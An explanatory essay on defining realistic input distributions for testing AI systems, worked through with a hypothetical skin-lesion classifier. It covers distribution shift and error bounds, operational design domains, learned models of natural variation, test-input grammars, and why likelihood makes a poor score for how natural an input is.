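# Defining a realistic input distribution for an AI system, and what happens when the definition is wrong

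## Why someone has to choose an input distribution

An input distribution specifies which inputs an AI system can receive and how often it receives each one. Developers need one before they can test a model, because the error rate depends on which inputs they count and in what proportions. They also need one to run an uncertainty probe, which is a search for inputs the model is unsure about, so that people can label or inspect them. Users supply the real proportions only after release, so until then testers have to work from an assumption.

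A hypothetical classifier labels photographs of skin lesions as harmless or suspicious (all numbers here are made up). It mislabels 4% of the photographs that clinic staff take with proper equipment and 20% of those that patients take with their phones. The developer assumes that 95% of the photographs will come from clinics, but after release 60% come from phones.

### Inputs, distributions and support

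The input space is the set of all inputs the model could accept. If the skin classifier accepts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, its input space contains every possible setting of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and nearly all of them look like television static. An input distribution assigns probability across this space, and its support is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. The support of a distribution that covers only clinic photographs excludes phone photographs as well as static.

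The training distribution produced the examples from which the model learned. The target distribution is the one on which the developer wants the model to do well, and the developer has to write it down or sample it before release. The deployment distribution is the one the system meets in use. Much of machine learning theory assumes that training and deployment match, but there are ordinary reasons why they don't. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In one, a person assembling a set of handwritten characters throws out the illegible ones, even though the system will meet illegible writing in use. In the other, models that predict electricity demand from past usage and weather fail once the climate changes and renewable sources come in. The developer of the skin classifier is closer to the handwriting collector, because tidy photographs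 from clinic archives are easier to get than photographs from patients' phones.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is impossible or very unlikely under a named reference distribution. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting such inputs for language models, defines an input x as OOD if p(x) < ε, where p is the reference distribution and ε is a threshold. The researcher picks both, so no photograph is OOD in itself. A phone photograph is OOD if the reference is the clinic archive. If the reference includes 5% phone photographs, a typical one is uncommon but not OOD. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, suggest kangaroos as a possible OOD object for self-driving cars because driving datasets mostly contain common urban objects. A dataset collected on country roads in Australia would presumably include kangaroos.

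Some papers use the term "OOD" more loosely. Tamang and colleagues call an entire test set OOD whenever its joint distribution of inputs and answers differs from that of the training data, and by that standard almost any deployed system is OOD all the time. Even after a researcher has named a reference, some ambiguity remains, because in practice the reference is a finite set of examples. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) points out that a different set would have changed the scores of some inputs. In its analysis, the instability falls with the square root of the number of reference examples in the class that the detector assigns to the input, so, other things equal, verdicts are least stable for rare classes.

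### When the inputs change and when the answers change

When a larger share of the photographs that a system checks for melanoma come from phones, the inputs have changed but the correct answer for each one has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. When dermatologists instead revise their criteria so that a lesion they used to call harmless counts as suspicious, some of the old labels become wrong, even if the same photographs arrive in the same proportions.

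Researchers name this other kind of change inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for any change in the relation between inputs and answers, while Li and colleagues use it for a change in which categories occur, such as the arrival of an animal that the training set lacked. It is safer to ask whether the right answer for a given input has changed, since the remedies differ. A developer can respond to an increase in phone photographs by collecting and labelling more of them, but if the criteria are revised, the developer has to relabel existing photographs.

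*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) considers inputs that are in the support of the target distribution but not of the training distribution. The training distribution defines no answer for these inputs, so nobody can say whether the answer has changed. The calculations below avoid this problem by assuming that correct answers don't change, as *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) also does.

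### Average error under a distribution

To score a model f on one input x, choose a loss: 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong, say. The average error of f under a distribution p is then

R_p(f) = E_{x∼p}[ loss(f, x) ]

where E stands for the average over inputs x that come from p, so that common inputs weigh more than rare ones. Textbooks call this quantity the risk. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real system, since nobody has the full distribution, and so testers take a sample of n inputs and average the losses, giving each one a weight of 1/n. With enough inputs from p the sample average settles close to R_p(f). If the sample came from some other distribution, it settles close to the average error under that one instead.

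For the skin classifier, the assumed mix gives 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%, and the real mix gives 0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 20% = 13.6%.

| | Clinic photographs | Phone photographs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error within the group | 4% | 20% | |
| Assumed mix | 95% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Real mix | 40% | 60% | 13.6% |

In a thousand photographs the developer expected 48 mistakes and gets 136. The model is the same model, and it does exactly as well on each kind of photograph as the tests showed. (This takes for granted that phone photographs in use resemble the phone photographs in the test, which is a further assumption about the distribution.)

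Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, writes this kind of gap as an exact product of the change in the mix and the difference in error between the groups. Poudel's groups are calm and crisis periods, but the same algebra applies to photographs. The share from phones rose by 0.55 and the error rates differ by 0.16, so the gap is 0.55 × 0.16 = 0.088, the 8.8 points between 4.8% and 13.6%. If either factor is zero, there is no gap. A developer who guesses the mix badly can therefore still forecast the average error correctly if the model does equally well on both groups, as can one whose model is terrible on phone photographs if the guess about the mix is right.

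The product is useful only to someone who knows both error rates. If the test set had contained no phone photographs, the developer would have reported 4%, and adding more clinic photographs would not have revealed the 20% error rate on phone photographs. The test set needs at least a few phone photographs before the developer can reweight the results to match a new mix, counting each phone photograph 12 times (0.60 / 0.05) and each clinic photograph 0.42 times. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that when the support of the available data does not cover the support of the target, it may be impossible to estimate the target error consistently without further assumptions.

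### How much a general guarantee is worth

One might hope to skip the details and show that, if the assumed distribution is roughly right, the error estimate must be roughly right as well. There is a theorem of this form. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions p and q, written TV(p, q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. For any loss between 0 and 1, with correct answers unchanged,

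|R_p(f) − R_q(f)| ≤ TV(p, q).

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states the underlying lemma for any function with values between 0 and 1. When the loss is either 0 or 1, the lemma holds because the average error is the probability of the event "the model gets this input wrong", and TV is by definition the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

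For the skin classifier, the event whose probability differs most between the assumed and real mixes is "this photograph came from a phone". Its probability is 5% under the assumed mix and 60% under the real one, so TV is 0.55. By the theorem, the real error is within 55 points of 4.8%, so it is at most 59.8%. The real error is actually 8.8 points above 4.8%, so the bound holds, but it is too loose to convince a hospital to buy the classifier.

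Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, trace this bound to work by Ben-David and colleagues in 2010 and call it over-pessimistic because it allows the model's errors to lie anywhere. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives a small example of how loose the bound can be. In it, p spreads its probability evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and q does so over the lower half. The total variation distance is 1/2, but no input is more than twice as common under q as under p, so the error can at most double. A model with 1% error under p therefore has at most 2% error under q, while the total variation bound would allow 51%.

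Bounding the error by how much more common an input can become helps far less for the skin classifier. Phone photographs become 12 times as common, so the bound is 12 × 4.8% = 57.6%, hardly better than 59.8%. (The sharper bound that Siry and colleagues derive is also 57.6% here.) No argument from the same facts can improve on it, because a classifier could reach that figure. If it got every clinic photograph right and 96% of phone photographs wrong, its error would be 4.8% under the assumed mix and 57.6% under the real one. A classifier with all its errors on clinic photographs would also have an error of 4.8% in the test, but 2.0% in use. Someone who knows the test score and both mixes, but not where the errors fall, can only place the real error between 2.0% and 57.6%.

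The distance between distributions is a poor guide to harm for the same reason. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) separates harmful shifts from benign ones, in which the inputs change but performance need not suffer. If the skin classifier had kept its 4% error rate on phone photographs, the distance would still be 0.55, but the shift would have done no harm.

### What a model's uncertainty adds

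If the developer cannot foresee the inputs, perhaps the model's uncertainty could flag the troublesome ones as they arrive. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the two kinds of uncertainty that researchers commonly distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the data. A photograph may be so blurred that expert dermatologists would disagree about it, and a million more photographs of the same quality would not resolve the disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. For example, the skin classifier was trained on few phone photographs and might do better after training on many.

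A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points, and see where their predictions differ. The models tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where they don't. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier findings that independently trained models often agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. They don't always disagree on OOD inputs, because models trained on the same archive can share a blind spot and agree on the wrong answer. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, notes that researchers use variance for ensembles and mutual information for Bayesian models, which makes the methods hard to compare.

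Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticize this division in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that the field uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They also argue that how much uncertainty new data would remove depends on how the data is gathered. For example, the classifier's uncertainty about phone photographs may be easy to remove by collecting phone photographs but nearly impossible to remove by collecting more photographs from clinics. They warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign that people can trust it, and that people have to check its predictions against an outside source of answers, which requires someone to choose the inputs to check.

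### Why nobody can decline to choose

A developer who tests on whatever data are at hand, perhaps to stay neutral, still adopts an input distribution. Averaging results over a folder of photographs gives each photograph equal weight, so if 950 of every 1,000 came from clinics, the developer has adopted the 95/5 mix, whether or not they noticed.

Reporting the 4% and the 20% separately is better, and lets a hospital that knows its own mix calculate its own average. Someone still has to choose a distribution, because the 20% is itself an average over some collection of phones, rooms and patients, and patients with older phones might see 30%. Reporting the worst case instead of an average avoids choosing proportions, but still requires choosing the support, the set of inputs to consider. The whole input space includes images of static, for which "harmless" and "suspicious" are both meaningless,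 so someone has to decide which images count as natural, and there are several ways to do that.

Waiting to learn the right mix from the data may not work either. Using 25 years of global equity indices, Poudel found that a penalty computed from the share of crisis periods that later occurred tracked the real gaps between training and deployment fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.729). A version computed from the training period alone showed no significant correlation. This is one independent researcher's result in one field, and financial crises are rarer and less predictable than a drift towards phone photographs. Still, the developer of the skin classifier was in the same position at release, with good error rates for each group but no record of the mix to come.

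Uncertainty scores have the same dependence. An OOD score needs a reference set, and an ensemble's disagreement depends on what its members were trained on. An uncertainty probe can only return inputs from the pool or space that someone gave it to search. It will find difficult clinic photographs if it searches the clinic archive, but it may well return static if it searches every possible image.

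## Deciding what counts as a natural input

Nobody expects a patient to send the skin classifier an image of television static, but it is harder to decide whether to expect a photograph of a mole taken through a wet shower door, or a photograph of a printed photograph. An input is natural if it fits the researcher's stated definition of what the system could receive in use, so the word has no meaning without that definition. To write this definition, researchers can collect past inputs, write down operating conditions, learn from data how inputs vary, ask people what seems plausible, or specify a process that generates inputs. Most projects probably combine several of these methods.

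### Samples of past use

The developer of the skin classifier could take every photograph that a clinic's advice service received last year and assume that future photographs will look like those and arrive in the same proportions. Chatbot developers do much the same when they test on conversation logs. Developers then don't have to guess how common each kind of input is, and the records include inputs that nobody would have thought to invent, such as a photograph with a ruler lying across half the lesion.

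A developer who does this assumes that next year's users will resemble last year's and, less obviously, that they will treat the new system as they treated the old one. Patients who sent photographs to a nurse knew she would ask for another if the first was blurred, and they may take more or less care with an app. The sample also leaves out everyone who had no access to the old service, and it can miss rare inputs by chance. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a lesion under a tattoo, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none, and the developer won't be able to tell from the sample that such photographs are missing.

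Records of past use are a suitable source of inputs for a system that replaces a similar one and whose users change slowly. The main difficulties are getting permission to use the records and paying experts to label them. A new kind of product has no records to sample.

### Written operating conditions

A self-driving car may be sold in places where it has never driven, so carmakers specify operating conditions as well as collecting records. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can restrict weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road.

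ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard on the subject, sorts the conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, bridges), environment (weather, light, data connections) and moving things (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Conditions can depend on one another. In one of the draft's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h in rain. Under the draft, a developer who writes only "rainfall" commits to handling every kind of rain that the standard lists under that heading. If the car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the developer has to write that figure down. The final version, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), still sets out a hierarchy of conditions and a format for stating them.

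A draft United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users for which they designed an automated driving system, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving in June 2026. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how the vehicles perform after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

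An ODD describes the conditions engineers designed the car to handle, which may differ from those it will meet. ISO uses a separate term, the target operational domain, for the real conditions where the car is deployed, and BSI (2023) notes that these may fall outside the ODD. ISO's draft states that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain. It therefore calls for an objective ODD boundary, a fallback manoeuvre for a car about to cross it, and tests outside it, for example to check that the system won't switch on there.

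Developers can also narrow the conditions a system is meant to handle. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, they may need to do this if they cannot demonstrate enough safety within the stated conditions. This is sensible for a car that cannot cope with snow, but it also lets a developer improve the safety figures by changing the definition. The developer of the skin classifier could declare phone photographs outside the domain and cut the forecast error from 4.8% to 4.0%, but patients would still send them. An ODD works as an input distribution only if something keeps other inputs out. A car can pull over when the rain gets too heavy, but an upload form accepts any image unless someone builds in a check.

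An ODD also specifies which conditions are included but not how often they occur. It might include light rain, for example, without indicating whether it rains one day in ten or one day in two. Software reliability engineers add these frequencies with an operational profile, which lists the things users do with a program and the probability of each. For a clinic's booking software, the profile might be 70% looking up an appointment, 25% making one and 5% cancelling one. Testers who run their tests in those proportions can use the failure rate in testing to estimate the failure rate in use. However, they have to measure or guess the proportions, and their tests leave out any operation that nobody listed. They also treat all bookings as alike, although the software may fail on a booking for a patient with two surnames and handle others correctly.

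Written conditions work best where people can measure the boundary, such as 2.5 mm of rain an hour. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot whose developer wants to allow "general health questions".

### Learned models of natural variation

No simple formula turns a photograph of a street sign on a clear day into one of the same sign in snow, so Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, proposed learning the transformation from data. They write it as G(x, δ), where x is the original image and δ is a short list of numbers that controls the conditions. One value of δ gives a dusting of snow and another gives a blizzard. They call the set of allowed values Δ. For some kinds of variation, such as rotation, G is known from geometry and doesn't have to be learned.

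To learn a G for snow, the researcher needs a set of clear images and a set of snowy ones. The two sets don't have to show the same signs, and the images don't need labels. Robey and colleagues used an existing image-translation network, MUNIT, which learns to separate what an image shows from the conditions it was taken in. Training adjusts G until its outputs, as a collection, resemble the snowy set. In the examples shown in the paper, δ consists of eight numbers between 0 and 1, so a search for difficult snow varies only those eight numbers, while a search over every possible input to the skin classifier varies 150,528. If G is good, the search for difficult snow cannot produce static.

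The researcher then trains the classifier, whose adjustable weights are w, to solve

min_w E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈Δ} loss(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

where D is the distribution of original images x and their correct labels y. The inner part looks for the conditions that make the current classifier do worst on each image. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under those conditions. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Robey and colleagues offer three approximations. One draws several values of δ at random and trains on those that give the highest loss. Another climbs towards a high loss by following the gradient with respect to δ. The third skips the search for the worst case and trains on a random assortment.

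The average over x depends on how often each input occurs, but the maximum over δ depends only on which values of δ are possible, so a blizzard counts as much as a dusting of snow even if blizzards come once in ten years. With the random assortment, drawing δ evenly from Δ does commit the researcher to frequencies for the weather, which may not match those of any real winter.

One experiment used street-sign images with six levels of snow, from 0 (none) to 5. The researchers learned G from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, trained the classifier on labelled images at level 0, and tested it on heavier snow than either had been trained on. At level 5 the classifier got 70.7% of images right. A network with ordinary training got 60.9%, even though its training data also included labelled images from level 2. At level 4 the classifier got 77.8%, only slightly more than the 77.3% for the better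 of the two rival methods.

Another experiment used photographs of everyday objects with artificial weather. A rival method that adds generic distortions did better in fog, 29.1% to 24.6%. In snow it scored only 1.1%, worse than guessing among 50 categories, so something may have gone wrong with that baseline. All of these results come from image classifiers of 2020. I read them as evidence that the method can work, not as a measure of how much it would help a current system.

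A researcher who defines natural inputs this way assumes that the range Δ is appropriate, that G is realistic, and that G does not change the correct answer. The last assumption fails when snow completely covers a stop sign, because the right answer changes from "stop" to "impossible to tell". For the skin classifier, the developer could learn a G that makes clinic photographs look like phone photographs. But phones alter colours and soften edges, and dermatologists use colour and edges to judge a lesion, so a G that blurred the border of a suspicious mole might produce an image that deserves a different label.

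The definition leaves out any variation for which nobody has collected many examples. Researchers can chain two learned models to cover a combination such as fog and low contrast, and they can reuse a model learned from other data, though it works less well. On one test with snowy street signs, ordinary training gave 52.0% accuracy. Using a snow model that Robey and colleagues had learned from photographs of other objects raised this to 62.2%, and using one learned from street signs raised it to 74.5%. The approach therefore suits a known nuisance with plenty of unlabelled examples, and much of the work is checking what G produces.

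### Human judgement of plausibility

People often do that check by looking at the images. Robey and colleagues show a gallery of generated images and describe them as perceptually realistic. A developer can use such judgements as the definition by showing each candidate image to a panel of dermatologists and asking whether a patient could have sent it.

People are good at rejecting absurd inputs that are hard to rule out by formula, such as a photograph of a mole that continues onto the bedsheet. But the definition then depends on the panel's experience. Dermatologists who work with clinic equipment may never have seen a photograph that a patient took alone at night with a cracked lens, and they may reject it. Experts are also much better at judging whether a photograph is possible than how common it is, and may have no idea whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. Each judgement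 takes expert time, and the developer needs a rule for cases where the experts disagree. Expert review is therefore more useful for checking a few hundred outputs of another method than for defining millions of inputs.

### Grammars and generative models

Programs that read structured files, such as web-page styles or JavaScript code, come with rules about which files are valid. Testers can use the rules as a definition. A context-free grammar builds valid inputs piece by piece. In a grammar for arithmetic, an expression can be a single term or an expression plus a term, and a digit can be anything from 0 to 9. These rules fix the support. Soremekun, Pavese and colleagues, in *Inputs from Hell*, add frequencies by counting how often sample inputs use each option:

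probability of an option = times the samples use that option / times they use its rule

One example starts from the single sample 1 * (2 + 3). The digits 1, 2 and 3 each get a probability of one third, and the other seven digits get zero. The resulting probabilistic grammar produces inputs such as 3 * 1 * 3.

Testers can then invert the frequencies to get valid inputs that the samples lack. They replace each count with its reciprocal and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the samples use one option 8 times and its only alternative twice, the first option's probability falls from 80% to 20%, because (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/2) = 0.2. Options with a count of zero get infinite weight, so they split all the probability equally, and in the example each of the seven missing digits gets one seventh. The inverted grammar produces long strings of divisions and subtractions, none of which appear in the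 sample.

Soremekun and colleagues tried this on 20 Java programs. They learned from five files for each input format and generated 100,000 inputs by each method. The common inputs ran 96% of the program functions that the original files ran, and the uncommon ones ran 82%. Each method triggered nine kinds of error, four of them shared, so a tester who used only common inputs would have missed five kinds.

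In another of their experiments, they generated 100,000 inputs for each of 15 known errors, with every option in the grammar equally likely, and none of the errors occurred. When they learned the frequencies from at most five files that had caused an error, the grammar reproduced all 15. The comparison favours the learned grammar because it had the failing files to learn from, but it shows that a tester who knows only which inputs are possible, and not how frequent they are, may find very little.

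A tester who uses such a grammar relies on the sample files as well as the rules. Soremekun and colleagues found similar coverage whether they learned from one file or fifty, but they measured coverage against the samples themselves, so the result is not evidence that five files represent what users send. The grammar also ignores meaning, so one for hospital records could easily produce a patient who is discharged before being admitted. Grammars suit inputs with a strict format, but writing one for an unusual format can take a lot of work. They can also generate inputs that follow an operational profile. Soremekun and colleagues cite earlier work by Poulding and colleagues that used a probabilistic grammar to imitate normal operation.

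For free text, a developer might instead fix a language model, a prompt and its settings, and define natural messages as whatever the model generates. This takes little effort, and other people can sample from the same source. But the messages will reflect that model's habits. It may rarely produce the half-finished messages that real patients send, and there are no written rules that someone could check for the omission.

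### Choices inside any definition

Developers also have to choose what counts as one input. For a chatbot, it could be a message, a conversation or an episode (a whole task, including the files and search results the system reads). Suppose that 90 out of 100 conversations contain two user messages each and the other 10 contain forty each. The long conversations make up 10% of the conversations but 69% of the messages (400 of 580). If the chatbot mostly fails in long conversations, its failure rate per message will be very different from its failure rate per conversation. Sampling single messages also removes the context before them, and a message like "yes, do that" is impossible to assess without it.

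The next choice is whose inputs count. A definition based on current customers leaves out the people the next sales contract will bring in, and "users" may or may not include children, staff who test the product, or other software. The time window also matters, because photographs from July show more sunburn than photographs from January. A full year of photographs covers the seasons, but some come from phones that people have since replaced.

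Data cleaning often excludes inputs without anyone regarding the exclusions as part of the definition. An engineer deletes duplicates, blurred images and files above a certain size, each for a good reason, and ends up with a dataset that no longer matches what the live system will receive. It helps to record how many inputs each step removes and what the live system will do when it receives one of them.

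Finally, the developer can specify how often each kind of input occurs or only which inputs can occur (the support). A range of frequencies is a reasonable compromise for a developer who is unsure. If the skin classifier's developer had committed to a phone share between 5% and 30%, they would have forecast an error rate between 4.8% and 8.8%. The forecast would still have been wrong, because the real share was 60%, but the developer would have been less confident in it.

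### Four hard cases

Snow on a self-driving car's camera is hard to classify in a city that has recorded no snow for 50 years. A sample of local driving contains none, and local drivers would call it implausible. Yet the record is just about compatible with a 6% chance of snow each year, which would produce 50 snowless years about 5% of the time (0.94^50, if the years are independent). Under ISO's rule about detail, written conditions that list "weather" include snowfall, while conditions that list "rain below 2.5 mm an hour" do not. It is probably sensible to leave snow out of the average and test separately whether the car detects it and stops.

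If a company lets customers' software contact its chatbot, prompts from other AI agents are ordinary traffic, even when they look unnatural to a human judge. An agent might ask for a refund with four hundred words of numbered instructions, which a person is unlikely to write. The developer should state explicitly whether the population includes AI agents. This decision also affects the choice of sampling unit, since one agent could send hundreds of messages in an hour and dominate a sample of messages.

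People send pasted error logs to programming assistants all the time, but automatic filters may throw them out. A likelihood score may rank a message with "why?" and 3,000 lines of timestamps as strange because it hardly resembles prose, and a length limit may remove it during cleaning. A grammar can describe a log's format well, but a realistic log also has to come from a fault that could really occur, which the grammar alone does not ensure.

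A patient might darken a mole with an eyebrow pencil to get an earlier appointment. If patients can do this, the resulting images belong in the support of the distribution, although some people would call them unnatural because of the intention behind them. The formal definition doesn't depend on intention. Robey and colleagues point out that the standard attack on image classifiers, which adds a small disturbance to the pixels, is a special case of their model of variation, with G(x, δ) = x + δ. The frequency of pencilled moles is hard to predict from last year's share, because people who are trying to mislead a system change their behaviour when they learn what works. The developer should therefore report results on these images separately from the average.

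### A written commitment for the skin classifier

Before release, the developer could write down something like this (the numbers are again made up):

- Unit: one photograph of one skin lesion. If someone sends several of the same lesion, only the first counts.
- Senders: staff and adult patients of the clinics that have bought the classifier. No automated senders.
- Period: the first twelve months after release.
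- Exclusions: photographs of printed photographs, lesions under tattoos, and images in which a dermatologist cannot see the whole lesion. The clinic sends these to a dermatologist without a verdict from the classifier.
- Frequencies: 95% clinic photographs and 5% phone photographs, based on last year's records from the advice service.
- Forecast: 4% error on clinic photographs, 20% on phone photographs and 4.8% overall.
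- Observations that would show the definition or forecast to be wrong: fewer than 30 or more than 70 phone photographs among the first 1,000; more than 57 mistakes among the first 200 phone photographs that dermatologists check; more than 20 excluded images among the first 1,000 uploads; or a change in the criteria by which dermatologists call a lesion suspicious.

The limits on phone photographs come from the forecast that they will make up 5% of images. The developer should expect 50 in the first 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the limits of 30 and 70 are each roughly three standard deviations away. The limit of 57 mistakes is also roughly three standard deviations above the expected 40. The limit of 20 excluded images is a judgement about how many the dermatologists can handle.

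With the real share of 60%, the developer would not have to wait for 1,000 photographs, because the first 20 would contain about 12 from phones instead of the expected one. The check on mistakes could take much longer. If the developer is right about the 5% share, it will take about 4,000 photographs to get 200 from phones, and the dermatologists then have to label them.

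## Turning the definition into a sample or a score

The written commitment for the skin classifier describes the photographs the developer expects, but the developer can't run the model on a description. The developer can turn the definition into a sample, which is a set of photographs that fit it, or into a score, which is a function that takes any image and returns a number for how natural it is. A sample is enough to estimate the average error. A probe that generates images nobody has collected also needs a score to measure how natural they are.

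The score is much harder to build than the sample. To get a sample, the developer can draw 950 clinic photographs and 50 phone photographs from last year's records without being able to say what makes any of them natural. A score has to return a sensible number for every possible setting of the 150,528 pixel values, including kinds of image its designer never imagined. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, notes that researchers have had some success at detecting particular flaws, but much less at building functions that stay reliable when a program searches for inputs that score well. Such a search can run into any flaw, and a score's weaknesses often appear only once the search begins.

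### Likelihood as a score

A generative model learns a distribution p(x) from examples. Many such models can also calculate p(x) for a given input, which is called the input's likelihood. For continuous inputs, the likelihood is a density (probability per unit of volume), so it can be larger than 1. It seems reasonable to treat inputs with a high likelihood as natural and reject the rest.

A normalizing flow is one model that gives the number exactly. It is a reversible network f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers, and training pushes these lists to resemble draws from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve). The log-likelihood is then

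log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_Z is the simple distribution and the last term measures how much f stretches the space around x. Training adjusts f to make the average log-likelihood of the training images as high as possible.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), researchers at DeepMind tested whether this works as a score. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and compared its likelihoods for unseen CIFAR-10 images with those for photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They repeated the comparison with a model trained on clothing images (FashionMNIST), using handwritten digits (MNIST) as the unfamiliar images. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means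 a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Unseen images from the same collection | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Both models gave the foreign images the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. This means that the model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers, on average, about 2^3300 times the density. The whole range of likelihoods had moved, not just those of a few odd images. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood.

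Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less around those averages in all three colour channels. A log-density that curves downwards from a central peak is higher on average for images clustered near that peak. When the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both collections rose. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. The researchers call their derivation a crude approximation, and it covers only a simplified version of Glow, but the greying experiment supports it.

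Those models are now eight years old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images to which diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, assign the highest density. The search produced blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. The paper also links high likelihood to small PNG file size. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that a recent flow gave deliberately unusual images a higher likelihood than photorealistic ones. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, describes unexpectedly high likelihoods for foreign inputs as a common fault of flows.

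### Why the densest input is not a typical one

A generative model can be a good sampler and still give the highest density to something it never produces. The clearest example needs no neural network. Draw 1,000 independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and treat the whole list as one input x. If r is the distance of x from the origin, then

log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − r²/2

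and the densest point is the origin, where r = 0 and all 1,000 numbers are zero. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, so a sample has an r² near 1,000 and an r near 31.6. Nearly every sample lies between 29.5 and 33.7. At a radius of 31.6 the log-density is 500 nats below its value at the origin (one nat is a factor of e, about 2.72), which makes the origin about 10^217 times as dense as a typical sample.

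Samples rarely fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius from 31.6 multiplies the density by about 10^163 but divides the enclosed volume by about 10^301. Probability is density times volume, so the drop in volume outweighs the rise in density.

This suggests asking whether an input's density is about what a sample would have. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its samples, and x is typical if

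|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for a tolerance ε that the researcher picks. In the example H is about 1,419 nats and individual samples differ from it with a standard deviation of about 22, so a tolerance of 67 nats keeps roughly 99.7% of them. At the origin −log p(x) is only 919 nats, so the origin fails the test by a wide margin. The skin classifier's equivalent of the origin might be a smooth patch of average skin colour, which resembles every photograph a little and which no patient would send.

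Inputs with a finite number of possible values have the same problem. Theis gives the example of a coin that is slightly more likely to land heads. The single most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw a simulator produce it would suspect a bug.

### How density depends on representation

Density also depends on the units in which someone writes the input down. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that larger values are more common. The density at 0.9 is 1.8 and the density at 0.1 is 0.2. Now suppose that a different file format stores y = x⁴ instead. Anyone can recover x from y, so no information is lost. To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which y changes with x:

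p(y) = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²)

| | x = 0.9 | x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Density in terms of x | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Density in terms of y = x⁴ | 0.62 | 50 |
| Density in terms of x² | 1 | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, although the inputs are just as common as before. The chance that x falls between 0.095 and 0.105 is 0.2% in either format. Taking the fourth power narrows that interval to a width of about 0.00004, and the same probability over a narrower interval means a higher density. If the format stores x² instead, every value has the same density, so there is no ranking. Typicality cannot help either, because every input has exactly the average log-density.

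Le Lan and Dinh (2020) turn this into a general argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a reversible change of format should not affect which inputs count as anomalies. They then prove that, under mild conditions, some reversible change of format can give the inputs almost any densities. If the inputs have two or more dimensions, a change of format can even swap the densities of one normal and one abnormal input without changing the overall distribution. So one cannot identify anomalies from a perfect density without also justifying the choice of format.

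Digital images consist of whole numbers, so each file has a real probability that does not change when the files are renamed. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but somebody still has to decide which files count as the same input. In their example, about one in a thousand coloured pixels is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. A viewer would call the white pixels unusual. But the black pixels spread over about a thousand times as large a range of colours, so any particular shade of black is as rare as white, and the density does not single out white.

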